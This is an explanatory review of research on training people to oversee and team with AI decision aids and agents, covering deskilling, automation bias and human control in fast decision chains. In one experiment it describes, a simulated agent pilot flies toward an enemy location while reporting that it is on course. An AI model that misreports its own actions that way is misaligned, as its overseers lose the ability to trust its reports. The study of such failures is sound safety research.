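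The two hypothetical courses below illustrate the difference between useful and harmful suspicion. Both use the operator from the opening table, who made 89 correct decisions in 100.

| | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85 | 6 | 89 |
| After a course that makes the operator generally suspicious | 76 | 3 | 83 |
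| After a course that teaches what the aid's errors look like | 85 | 3 | 92 |

Both courses halve the number of errors that the operator accepts, so an instructor who tests trainees only on wrong advice would think the courses equally good. But the first makes the operator worse overall, because the operator catches three more errors and rejects nine more correct recommendations. As aids improve, operators can reject fewer correct recommendations before they do worse than if they had accepted all the advice. If an aid is right 98 times in 100, an operator who catches both errors but rejects three correct recommendations does worse than one who follows it blindly, at least if all mistakes do equal harm.

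Checking AI advice also takes time. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, a dispatcher who handles 40 calls in a busy hour would spend 20 minutes checking the advice on all of them. She needs to know which calls to check, such as those with a confused caller, a bad line or symptoms that don't fit the suggested priority. These cues have to come from the aid's record of errors, because a plausible cue that doesn't predict errors would waste her time.

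Trainees need many examples to learn to recognise an error, but if the aid is wrong on 30% of practice calls and 2% of real ones, they will learn to expect far too many errors. A course could deal with this in two stages. Dispatchers would first practise on calls with many errors, mixed with correct recommendations that look wrong at first, and the instructor would tell them that errors are much rarer in real work. They would then take a longer series of calls with errors at close to the real rate, so that they also get used to the aid being right. This plan follows from the experiments but has not been tested.

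The final test needs more AI errors than real work provides to measure whether a trainee catches them. If the AI gives wrong recommendations on 20 of 200 calls, for example, an instructor could report separately how many of those 20 the trainee rejected and how many of the 180 correct ones she followed.

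## Training people to work in a team with an AI agent

So far the dispatcher's AI has only advised her. Suppose the control room now gets an AI agent, a system that does part of the work itself. On the night of the storm, it answers half the calls and sends ambulances. By the time she sees one of its decisions, a crew may already be on the road.

The dispatcher and the agent now depend on each other. If the agent sends the last free ambulance to a broken ankle, she has none for a cardiac arrest. If she books a crew by radio without recording it, the agent may book the same one. They also hand work to each other. When the agent passes her a caller whose wife isn't breathing, she needs to know what he has already said so that he doesn't have to repeat his address. Nobody has time to discuss each step, so each has to predict what the other will do next.

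Working in a team with an AI agent takes more skills than judging its advice. People have to direct the agent by assigning it suitable tasks and setting clear limits, monitor it while doing their own work, and help it when it gets stuck. They also have to tell the agent what they intend to do early enough for it to use the information. They seem to neglect this when working with machines. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes an experiment in which drone teams with an artificial member performed as well as all-human teams of novices, but volunteered less information.

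### Teammate, dog or tool

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies of human-agent teams, which it defines as people and agents who pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities and keep coordinating. It excludes studies in which people merely used an AI tool. If working with an agent in this way is teamwork, trainers can use decades of research on human teams, as the training chapter in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) does from the start.

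The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *TG of the Month* notes that some researchers prefer to compare a person and an AI agent to a handler and a dog, with the person usually supervising, and that others reject "teammate" in favour of "tool". *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) collects essays on the same dispute.

The main worry about calling an AI agent a "teammate" is that people will trust it more than they should. Human colleagues have a rough idea of how other people think, so a searcher who regards a drone's AI agent as a colleague may expect it to notice that he has gone quiet, or to object to an order that makes no sense, when nobody has built it to do either. Calling the agent a "tool" can also mislead people, because they may not think to tell it what they plan to do next, and an agent that acts by itself needs that information.

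In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), some teams of three believed they were working with an advanced AI partner that was really an expert human. They performed worse and talked less than teams who knew that all their members were human. Their pupils also widened and they blinked more, which the researchers interpreted as signs of arousal. Over time they rated the supposed AI as more helpful and trustworthy, but their performance remained lower. The experiment compared "AI" with "human", so it can't settle whether an agent should be called a "teammate" or a "tool". But it gives trainers a reason not to treat growing trust in an agent as proof that the team is working well.

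### Teaching people to share information

*Teaming Up With an AI Agent*, an experiment published in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making in March 2026, tested whether people can efficiently learn the skills of working with an agent. An earlier experiment shows that it is hard to predict what a given kind of training will improve.

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), 30 teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had two volunteers, who served as navigator and photographer, and a pilot whom the researchers introduced as a computer program. The pilot was actually a person in another room following a script.

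Ten teams had coordination training. In their practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds instead of the usual 60 before sending or asking for important information. The researchers hoped that people would pick up this habit from the pilot. Another ten teams had calibration training, in which they learned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that they should keep trying when it did. The remaining ten had ordinary training. All the teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures in the last four. Sometimes equipment failed, for example when the photographer's screen lost its flight data. At other times the pilot failed, by misunderstanding messages or by flying to an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

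The researchers measured communication by dividing the number of times people offered information by the number of times they asked for it. Teams with coordination training had higher ratios than both other groups. They also processed targets more efficiently and overcame more of the pilot's failures than the teams with ordinary training. But they did no better when equipment failed, which was the problem the researchers had expected this training to help with.

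Calibration training did not help teams with the pilot's failures, as it was meant to. After the last mission, teams with this training agreed more than the others that they trusted the pilot, though scores on a longer questionnaire did not clearly differ. People who expect mistakes may be less disappointed by them. Each team encountered only three pilot failures, so every comparison rests on about 30 cases per group, and a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

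Johnson and colleagues mention earlier work in which an agent that communicated poorly seemed to make the people around it share less information too. If that result holds, the agent's behaviour during training affects what trainees learn, and those who practise with a slow, silent agent may learn to be silent themselves.

### A written guide or a practice flight

People have to get to know an agent before they can predict what it will do. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting to know an agent, with 60 volunteers in a computer game. Each volunteer flew one aircraft and a rule-based agent flew another. Together they had four minutes to identify ships or other targets as hostile or neutral and to find the range of the hostile ones' weapons, which meant flying within that range. The agent's aircraft could take more damage, so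 it made sense to give the agent the dangerous work.

Twenty people read a six-page model card, a document that describes how an AI system works and where it is strong or weak. Another 20 had a practice round with the agent, and the last 20 learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds and answered three quiz questions about what the agent would do.

| Preparation | Average score per round | Standard deviation | Quiz score (out of 3) |
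|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Model card | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

The average scores were nearly the same, and the difference in quiz scores could easily be due to chance. However, both prepared groups were quicker to send the agent after the weapons, while the third group moved towards this only in later rounds.

Players who read the model card left the most danger to the agent, and often all of it. This typically earned them about 1,300 points, 600 for the targets and 700 for keeping their own aircraft undamaged. But the agent couldn't check every weapon by itself in time for the early-finish bonus, which earned one player 1,260 points. Bowers and colleagues consider this approach too cautious. A rescue service might see it as an advantage, because many of the players who tried for the bonus lost more points through damage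 than they gained. The card readers' scores varied less, although that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

People who had practised were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities. Eight of them said this automatic mode worked well, compared with two in the other groups. Six people without practice avoided it because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment once points were at stake. But the practice group also reported more effort and frustration. Eight people who had read the cards said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

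Some people struggled to direct the agent at all. Seven of the 60 steered it from point to point so closely that they neglected their own aircraft, and some failed the round. An instructor would want to discover this problem before a real mission, and a written test wouldn't reveal it.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free exploration, but none of their groups received all three. Their volunteers were university students and staff who played video games, and the agent followed rules that fit into a six-page document. An agent built on a large neural network would be much harder to describe at that length.

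How instructors organise the practice may also matter. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught people to do an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. People who got early guidance in using the AI later worked with it much more consistently than people who learned at their own pace, and they tended to score higher. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier pilots with a design task, which found the same improvement in teaming but no gain in performance. Using an agent more only helps if it's good at the part of the job that people give it.

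### Swapping roles and rehearsing plays

In cross-training, team members learn each other's jobs. An instructor can explain the other job, let trainees watch it, or have them do it. A search-and-rescue leader who works with an AI-controlled drone could take the drone's place in an exercise. She would see only its camera picture and the messages it receives, and would have to choose where to search next. She would soon learn that the drone can't use an instruction like "check by the old mill" if its map doesn't show the mill.

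The swap is limited because the trainee would still think like a person, and she might conclude that the agent notices whatever she noticed in the same picture. The instructor should therefore replay the exercise afterwards with the real agent and show her where its choices differed from hers. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* cites cross-training as one of the forms of guided training that have helped people work with agents, but it didn't compare those forms.

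Even a leader who predicts the agent well can't work everything out during an emergency, but teams can settle some questions beforehand. A work agreement is a standing rule about who may do what, such as "the drone never leaves its sector without the leader's permission". A play, a term from team sports, is a rehearsed routine for a particular event, with a signal that starts it and a job for everyone. Neerincx and his co-authors include such routines in their guidelines for time-critical teams.

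Here is an invented play for a team searching a flooded valley with a drone. A leader on the ground has a tablet that shows the drone's position and the places where its AI agent has spotted possible survivors. A coordinator at the command post has a separate connection to the drone. The team has agreed that the link counts as lost after 20 seconds without an update.

1. The leader calls "link lost" on the voice radio and gives the time of the last update. From then on, she treats the map on her tablet as old.
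2. The drone, which has stopped receiving the tablet's signal, starts no new search. It circles at an agreed height, away from the helicopter route.
3. The coordinator checks her own connection. If it works, she says "I have the drone" and reads out its position, its remaining battery time and any new sightings.
4. The leader repeats these back and gives one instruction. The coordinator enters it and confirms over the radio when the drone starts to carry it out.
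5. If the coordinator has no connection either, she says "no drone". She marks the last area that it definitely finished and sends people to search the rest. After five minutes without any contact, the drone flies to the agreed landing place.
6. When the link returns, the leader compares the tablet with what the team has done by radio. She corrects the agent's list of searched areas and then says "link back", which ends the play.

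In the drone experiment by Johnson and colleagues, one failure stopped the photographer from sending messages to the pilot, and the remedy was also to route them through another team member. The danger in the valley is that the tablet may keep showing a neat map after the link has failed. Without the first step, the leader could send a crew to a place the drone has already ruled out. Without the last step, the agent could use its remaining battery to search a field where people have just been.

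Once the team knows the rehearsed response, instructors should vary the failure. If a communication link always fails completely in exercises, people may not recognise a link that delivers only every third message. They may also start the rehearsed response when the problem is that the agent has misunderstood them.

### Systems that learn from the expert

In co-learning, the agent and the person both adapt, whereas in the training described so far only the person does. Getting the agent to adapt is partly an engineering problem. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study with 119 participants, people scored higher with an agent that adapted to its partner's strategy than with either of two comparison agents.

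The person in the team needs exercises that make learning possible. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2021) tried two such exercises with 35 people in a simulated urban search and rescue. In one, people reviewed a report of what their robot had done. In the other, they taught the robot something new. A researcher secretly controlled the robot. The participants learned more about the robot, but they and the robot didn't perform better as a team.

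Cognitive Shadow is a decision aid that learns from experts as they work, building a statistical model of how an expert decides. It offers the operator advice either before a decision or when the operator's choice differs from the model's. The operator can respond, and the model adjusts. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues are preparing to test it on the surveillance of ships (*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, 2026). So far they have tested 35 people, 31 of them students, without any AI.

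The participants had to count how many of a ship's seven features looked suspicious. Up to two meant "friendly", three or four "uncertain", and five or more "suspect". In the three main scenarios, they recognised at least 95% of friendly ships but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones. When they were wrong, they tended to choose the less threatening category. Schulze and colleagues collected these data partly to train Cognitive Shadow.

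A system that learns from such decisions may copy the mistakes in them. Suppose an expert calls a ship suspect only when it has six suspicious features, and so wrongly labels every ship with five "uncertain". A model trained on her decisions will use the same wrong threshold. If she instead uses the correct threshold but makes a random mistake on one ship in ten, the model will mostly learn the correct threshold and can flag her mistakes. It can therefore catch her lapses of attention but not a mistaken belief. Worse, when she and the model make the same mistake, their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

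Cognitive Shadow's developers have added a second model that predicts when the first is likely to be wrong. This can help only if someone checks the first model against what the ships actually were. If it is checked only against the expert's decisions, a mistake that the model and the expert share counts as a success. In the simulation, the right answer follows from a count, but at sea people may never learn what a ship was carrying. It would be safer to train the system on cases with known outcomes, and to keep experts' hurried decisions out of the training data until someone has reviewed them.

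### How much has been tried under stress

None of these experiments both deliberately put people under acute stress and confirmed that they were stressed. Johnson and colleagues came closest to emergency conditions by giving teams between five and a half and ten minutes to overcome each failure. They recorded heart activity, but the analyses in their paper cover only performance, communication and trust. People who believed they were working with an AI had wider pupils, but this could reflect mental effort as easily as stress. The four-minute rounds in the aircraft game put all three groups under time pressure, so the experiment can't show whether a model card or a practice round loses less of its effect when time is short.

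The case for cross-training and plays with AI agents is inferred from other findings. A rehearsed play should require little working memory, which stress reduces. The closest test under stress is the team training by Driskell, Salas and Johnston, but their teams had no artificial members. If people working with an AI agent also focus only on their own tasks under stress, they will probably stop telling the agent what they are doing when it most needs that information. A human colleague might ask why communication has stopped, but an agent will ask only if its designers have built it to do so.

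## Keeping the skill to decide without the AI

The team in the flooded valley could carry on without its drone because its members still knew how to plan a search. If an AI agent had planned every search for two years, they might have forgotten how. Deskilling is the decline of an ability that people stop using because a machine does the work.

"Skill" can mean three abilities here. Unaided skill is being able to do the task with the aid switched off. Error detection is noticing when the aid gives a wrong answer. Takeover is understanding the situation and acting when the aid suddenly fails mid-task.

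A dispatcher may still prioritize calls well without an AI aid but stop judging them for herself when it is on, or be unable to take over fully when it fails. Suppose her instructor switches off the aid on a quiet morning and plays her 50 recorded calls, and she gives 47 of them the right priority. That afternoon, the aid gives a low priority to a man with "indigestion" and a cold sweat, and she accepts it because she no longer forms her own view while the aid is on. Two nights later, the aid freezes with nine calls open. She notices at once and could still rank the nine patients, but she doesn't know which crews are free because the aid had been tracking the ambulances.

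In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, and a test of hand-flying alone would have missed this.

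### Why routine help might erode skill

People need practice to keep a skill. When a reliable aid takes over part of a task, they practise that part less and are likely to get worse at it, which is called deskilling. The loss goes unnoticed while the aid works. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that designers leave people the cases that the machine can't handle, so people have to do the hardest work with little recent practice.

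The weak point in the argument that aids erode skill is the claim that they reduce practice. An autopilot clearly does, because the pilot's hands are off the controls. An aid that draws a box around a suspicious spot on a screen may not, because the doctor is still looking at the screen. She may search less because she is waiting for a box, or she may learn from each box what to look for.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

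In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this rate to test whether doctors at four Polish centres had lost skill after working with AI. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

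The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

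The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points to workload. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The real increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the installation. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed between the periods, and adjusting for age and sex may not have fully corrected for that.

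Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience can lose a skill in three months. He thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the AI was on, which makes his explanation plausible. If the doctors kept looking that way on days without the AI, they would find fewer adenomas even though they could still recognise one.

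Other doctors accept the result but interpret it differently. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it answers, prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". They suggest that doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or on deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But the original study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else, so reallocation is as unproven as deskilling.

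In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors call the work "hypothesis-generating". They also warn that trials could overstate the benefit of AI if doctors have already lost skill by using it. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI was introduced, and after a year of using it they find them in 28% with it and 22% without it. A trial started then would show a gain of six percentage points from AI, although patients are no better off than before it was introduced.

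### The Norwegian trial of 2026

Once the AI is gone, a changed habit should fade faster than a lost skill returns. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The outcome was the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

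| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days.

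The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had on average about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden some deskilling, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Averages over a whole phase would also hide a dip in the first week without AI. A clinic may be able to tolerate a dip that disappears after 30 patients, but a dispatcher whose AI fails during a storm needs her skill in the first ten minutes.

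Some evidence suggests that AI can even build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, and the researchers think frequent alerts had taught them to look thoroughly. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, it had only three doctors in each group, so one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference.

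In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing, which seems right. There is even less evidence in heart surgery. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) call the erosion of manual skill plausible but not established.

### Does expertise protect?

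Experts ought to be harder to mislead because they can check advice against their own knowledge. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, in an experiment that Sánchez describes in detail. The radiologists graded mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. They also saw grades that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first 10 grades correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

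| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was right, radiologists at all experience levels performed almost equally well. A hospital with a good AI system could therefore replace its experts with beginners and see little change in its results until the system made a mistake.

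The figures don't show how much damage the wrong advice did, because they compare it with right advice rather than no advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the cases correctly alone, right advice raised this by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. The AI was also wrong in 30% of cases, far more often than a system hospitals would buy, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

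Experts can also miss what an AI aid leaves unmarked. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten professionals who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

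Part of the problem may be that doctors are misled by wrong advice from any source, not only from AI. In another experiment from the review, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Doctors who have studied AI can be misled too. In one trial, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI received advice from a language model, and those whose advice contained planted errors reasoned less accurately. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm.

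Expertise seems to help people catch errors, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Skill at recognising aircraft may also have helped the West Point cadets resist wrong advice. But expertise doesn't clearly protect against deskilling, since the doctors in the Polish study were among the most experienced in any of this research.

### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, Patriot misclassified an allied aircraft as an incoming missile and the battery shot it down. Three airmen died in the two aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In the other incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

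Like Aegis, Patriot has a mode in which it fires by itself unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made this automatic mode the default, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time. But Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 brief that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the launch. According to the reviews they cite, training had relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Crews learned to react fast and trust the system's output, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to their confidence in it.

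The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It described the crew as fully trained, but said their training covered generic threats, not the threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. By that account, they had little practice in questioning the system, although they could operate it well.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the operating philosophy, displays, software and crew procedures, and recommended giving operators more awareness of engagements and more control over them. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents for years, argued that this would achieve little without better training. He wanted crews to develop expertise in air defence, because someone who has only learned a drill has no basis for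 judging the machine's answer.

The Navy used similar technology differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for querying an aircraft's identity may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the human, in contrast to the Army's bias towards the system.

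The contrast is useful, but a handful of accidents can't show which service had the safer approach. The manual appeared three years after Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, so it can't show how that crew had been taught. It also tells sailors to train until their actions are "almost second nature", which sounds a lot like drill. When time is short and no correct reply arrives, it tells them to assume that the contact is an enemy. A crew could follow that advice, distrust its equipment as instructed, and still shoot down an airliner with a broken transponder. Patriot also had to deal with ballistic missiles, which leave less time than most aircraft do.

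The Navy's procedure builds practice into ordinary work. Sailors who identify contacts by hand every day don't need a special exercise to keep that skill, though they may still need one to learn to catch the system's errors.

### How pilots train for surprise

Startle is a brief reflex, the jolt that follows a bang or a sudden alarm. Surprise is the confusion that follows when events don't match what a person expected. It can last much longer, because the person has to work out what is going on before responding sensibly.

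In 2009, inconsistent speed readings caused the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 to shut off over the Atlantic. The crew's response stalled the aircraft, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and it crashed with 228 people on board. A stall warning sounded, but according to Kahn and colleagues, there were so many simultaneous alerts that it was very hard to recognise what was happening. Critics also suspected that highly automated aircraft had weakened pilots' flying skills. The crash alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and even a pilot with excellent flying skills would still have had to recognise the stall.

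Airlines have long made pilots practise emergencies in simulators, often the same few in a familiar order. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had trained for, such as a stall. The pilots responded very well when an emergency came in the usual way, but when the same emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were less reliable and varied much more from pilot to pilot. In their regular tests they had always known what was wrong, so they had practised responding to an emergency but not recognising one.

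In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested whether unpredictable, varied practice prepares pilots better for surprises. Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in a simulator of an aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised the problems in a predictable way, while the other ten didn't know what was coming and practised in varying circumstances. The second group took longer to identify the problems during practice. But in a final surprise test that required both groups to apply what they had learned, the second group understood the problem better and flew better.

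This is the most direct evidence for training with unannounced failures, though it comes from only 20 people, and the researchers tested them soon after practice. The more effective training looked worse during practice, so instructors who judge a course by how smoothly the exercises run will tend to choose the less effective one.

European rules now require airlines to teach crews about startle and surprise. Some courses include a short mental routine, such as calming down, observing, and only then making a plan. In a later simulator trial by Landman and her colleagues, pilots who had learned such a routine made better decisions, but it seemed to distract some of them from urgent tasks. A dispatcher whose screen freezes probably has five seconds for the routine, but a pilot close to the ground may not.

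All these trials concern aircraft failures, in which pilots usually know that something is wrong even if they can't tell what. When an AI aid recommends the wrong priority with no sign of trouble, nothing startles the user. Surprise training therefore prepares people to take over but does little to help them detect the AI's errors.

### A practice schedule

The schedule below is for dispatchers who use an AI aid. No study has tested the whole schedule, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

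| Practice | How often | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls without the aid, before it goes into service | Once | Later scores mean little without a starting point |
| Recorded calls without the aid | Monthly | Deskilling is plausible but disputed, and the interval is a guess |
| Recorded calls with the aid, some with wrong advice | Every three months | Experiments show that experts accept wrong advice; the evidence that practice helps comes mostly from older automation |
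| Unannounced failure of the aid during a busy simulated shift | Twice a year | Simulator trials with pilots |

Van de Sande and colleagues propose "AI-off practice" in routine work or in simulation, and want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. Simulation is safer when the AI does more good than harm, because switching it off in real work puts patients at greater risk.

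Instructors should tell dispatchers that the aid will fail during exercises, but not when or how. Velicki and colleagues list failures for surgeons to practise, including lost navigation, corrupted data, wrong prompts, and a disagreement between the algorithm and what the surgeon finds. For a dispatcher, the aid might freeze in one exercise and show ambulance positions that are ten minutes old in the next. In a third, it might work perfectly after a false rumour that it has failed, so that she doesn't learn to abandon it at the first sign of trouble. Exercises should begin with calls already open, because most of the work in taking over from the aid is working out the current state of the calls and ambulances. Once dispatchers can take over reliably, instructors can add pressure step by step, as in stress exposure training.

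A monthly session of 20 calls is useful practice, but it is too short to show reliably whether a dispatcher is losing the skill. A dispatcher who still averages 90% correct will score 16 or lower about 13% of the time, while one who has declined to 80% will score 17 or higher about 41% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a decline from 90% to 80%, an instructor needs roughly 200 calls before and 200 after. Ten dispatchers handling 20 calls each would complete 200 in a month, enough to check whether the control room as a whole is losing the skill. A single dispatcher would need ten months to complete the same number.

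The control room can then adjust the interval to its own results. If unaided scores stay steady for a year, it can hold these sessions less often and use the time to practice handling wrong advice and takeovers. If scores fall, it should hold the sessions more often while it checks whether a change in workload or staffing is the cause, a possibility the Polish study couldn't rule out.

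## What it takes to be engaged in a fast decision chain

A dispatcher who has kept her skill may still get no chance to use it. Suppose the control room's AI agent sends ambulances by itself unless she presses "stop" within ten seconds. With six calls open, she will seldom read the agent's decision in time, even though she formally oversees every dispatch.

### Time, information, skill and authority

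A decision chain is the sequence of steps and people between the first information and the action. Someone in the chain is effectively engaged if they have the time, information, skill and authority to change the decision, and use them. The dispatcher could lack any one of these and have the rest. She might have a full minute but see only "priority 3" on her screen, with nothing to show why she might disagree. If the screen also showed the caller's words, a newcomer might not recognise "indigestion and a cold sweat" as a possible heart attack. A veteran would, but she might need a supervisor's consent to change the priority, and the supervisor might be on another line.

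People can also have all four and not use them. The officer who advised the captain of the Vincennes on air threats had the airliner's altitude in front of him and didn't look at it.

Skill is the only one of the four that a course can directly improve. Time depends mostly on staffing and pace, information mostly on the systems, and authority mostly on the rules. An organisation that responds to every bad decision by retraining the operator may leave the cause in place.

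Requiring approval guarantees only that somebody agreed before the action. Witnesses told Congress that this may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that people who want a "human in the loop" often picture someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983, when a computer system reported an American missile launch, Petrov chose not to alert his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the alarm was false. An approval step does not ensure that the person approving has any grounds to doubt the system.

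Only a test that includes wrong recommendations can show whether people are engaged. If one officer carefully checks 1,000 correct recommendations and another clicks through them, their approval records will be the same.

People can also be engaged without having their hands on the controls. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots are told to watch closely and stay "out of the loop". People make the useful decisions earlier, when they determine whether the aircraft is fit to launch and how the computer should fly it.

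### Choices made earlier in the chain

By the time a commander approves a strike, other people have chosen which data to collect, classified what the data show and narrowed the possible actions to a few. If his staff bring him three plans that are all air strikes, he can pick the best one without considering whether to wait. Similarly, a dispatcher may overlook a nearby fire engine with a defibrillator if her decision aid lists only the three nearest ambulances.

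The US military now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System for much of this earlier work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the system combines more than 150 data inputs and supports everything from targeting to command and control. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson traces the design to a colonel who wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, with a white dot that a user could click to get a target's coordinates. A dot is quick to understand, but it doesn't show how old the record behind it is or who last looked at the place unless the designers add that information.

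Reviewing a finished recommendation is also a different job from producing one. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that AI in military headquarters shifts the officer's work from building the analysis to questioning it. Someone who has built a plan knows which assumptions they were unsure of, but a reviewer has to find them, perhaps in a text that shows no sign of doubt.

### How long a check takes

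For a person to change a decision, the time available has to cover four steps:

available time ≥ noticing + understanding + checking + acting

Say a dispatcher needs 5 seconds to notice a new recommendation, 10 to understand it, 30 to check it and 10 to change it, or 55 in all. If the agent gives her only 40 seconds, she gets no benefit from checking, because the ambulance leaves before she finishes.

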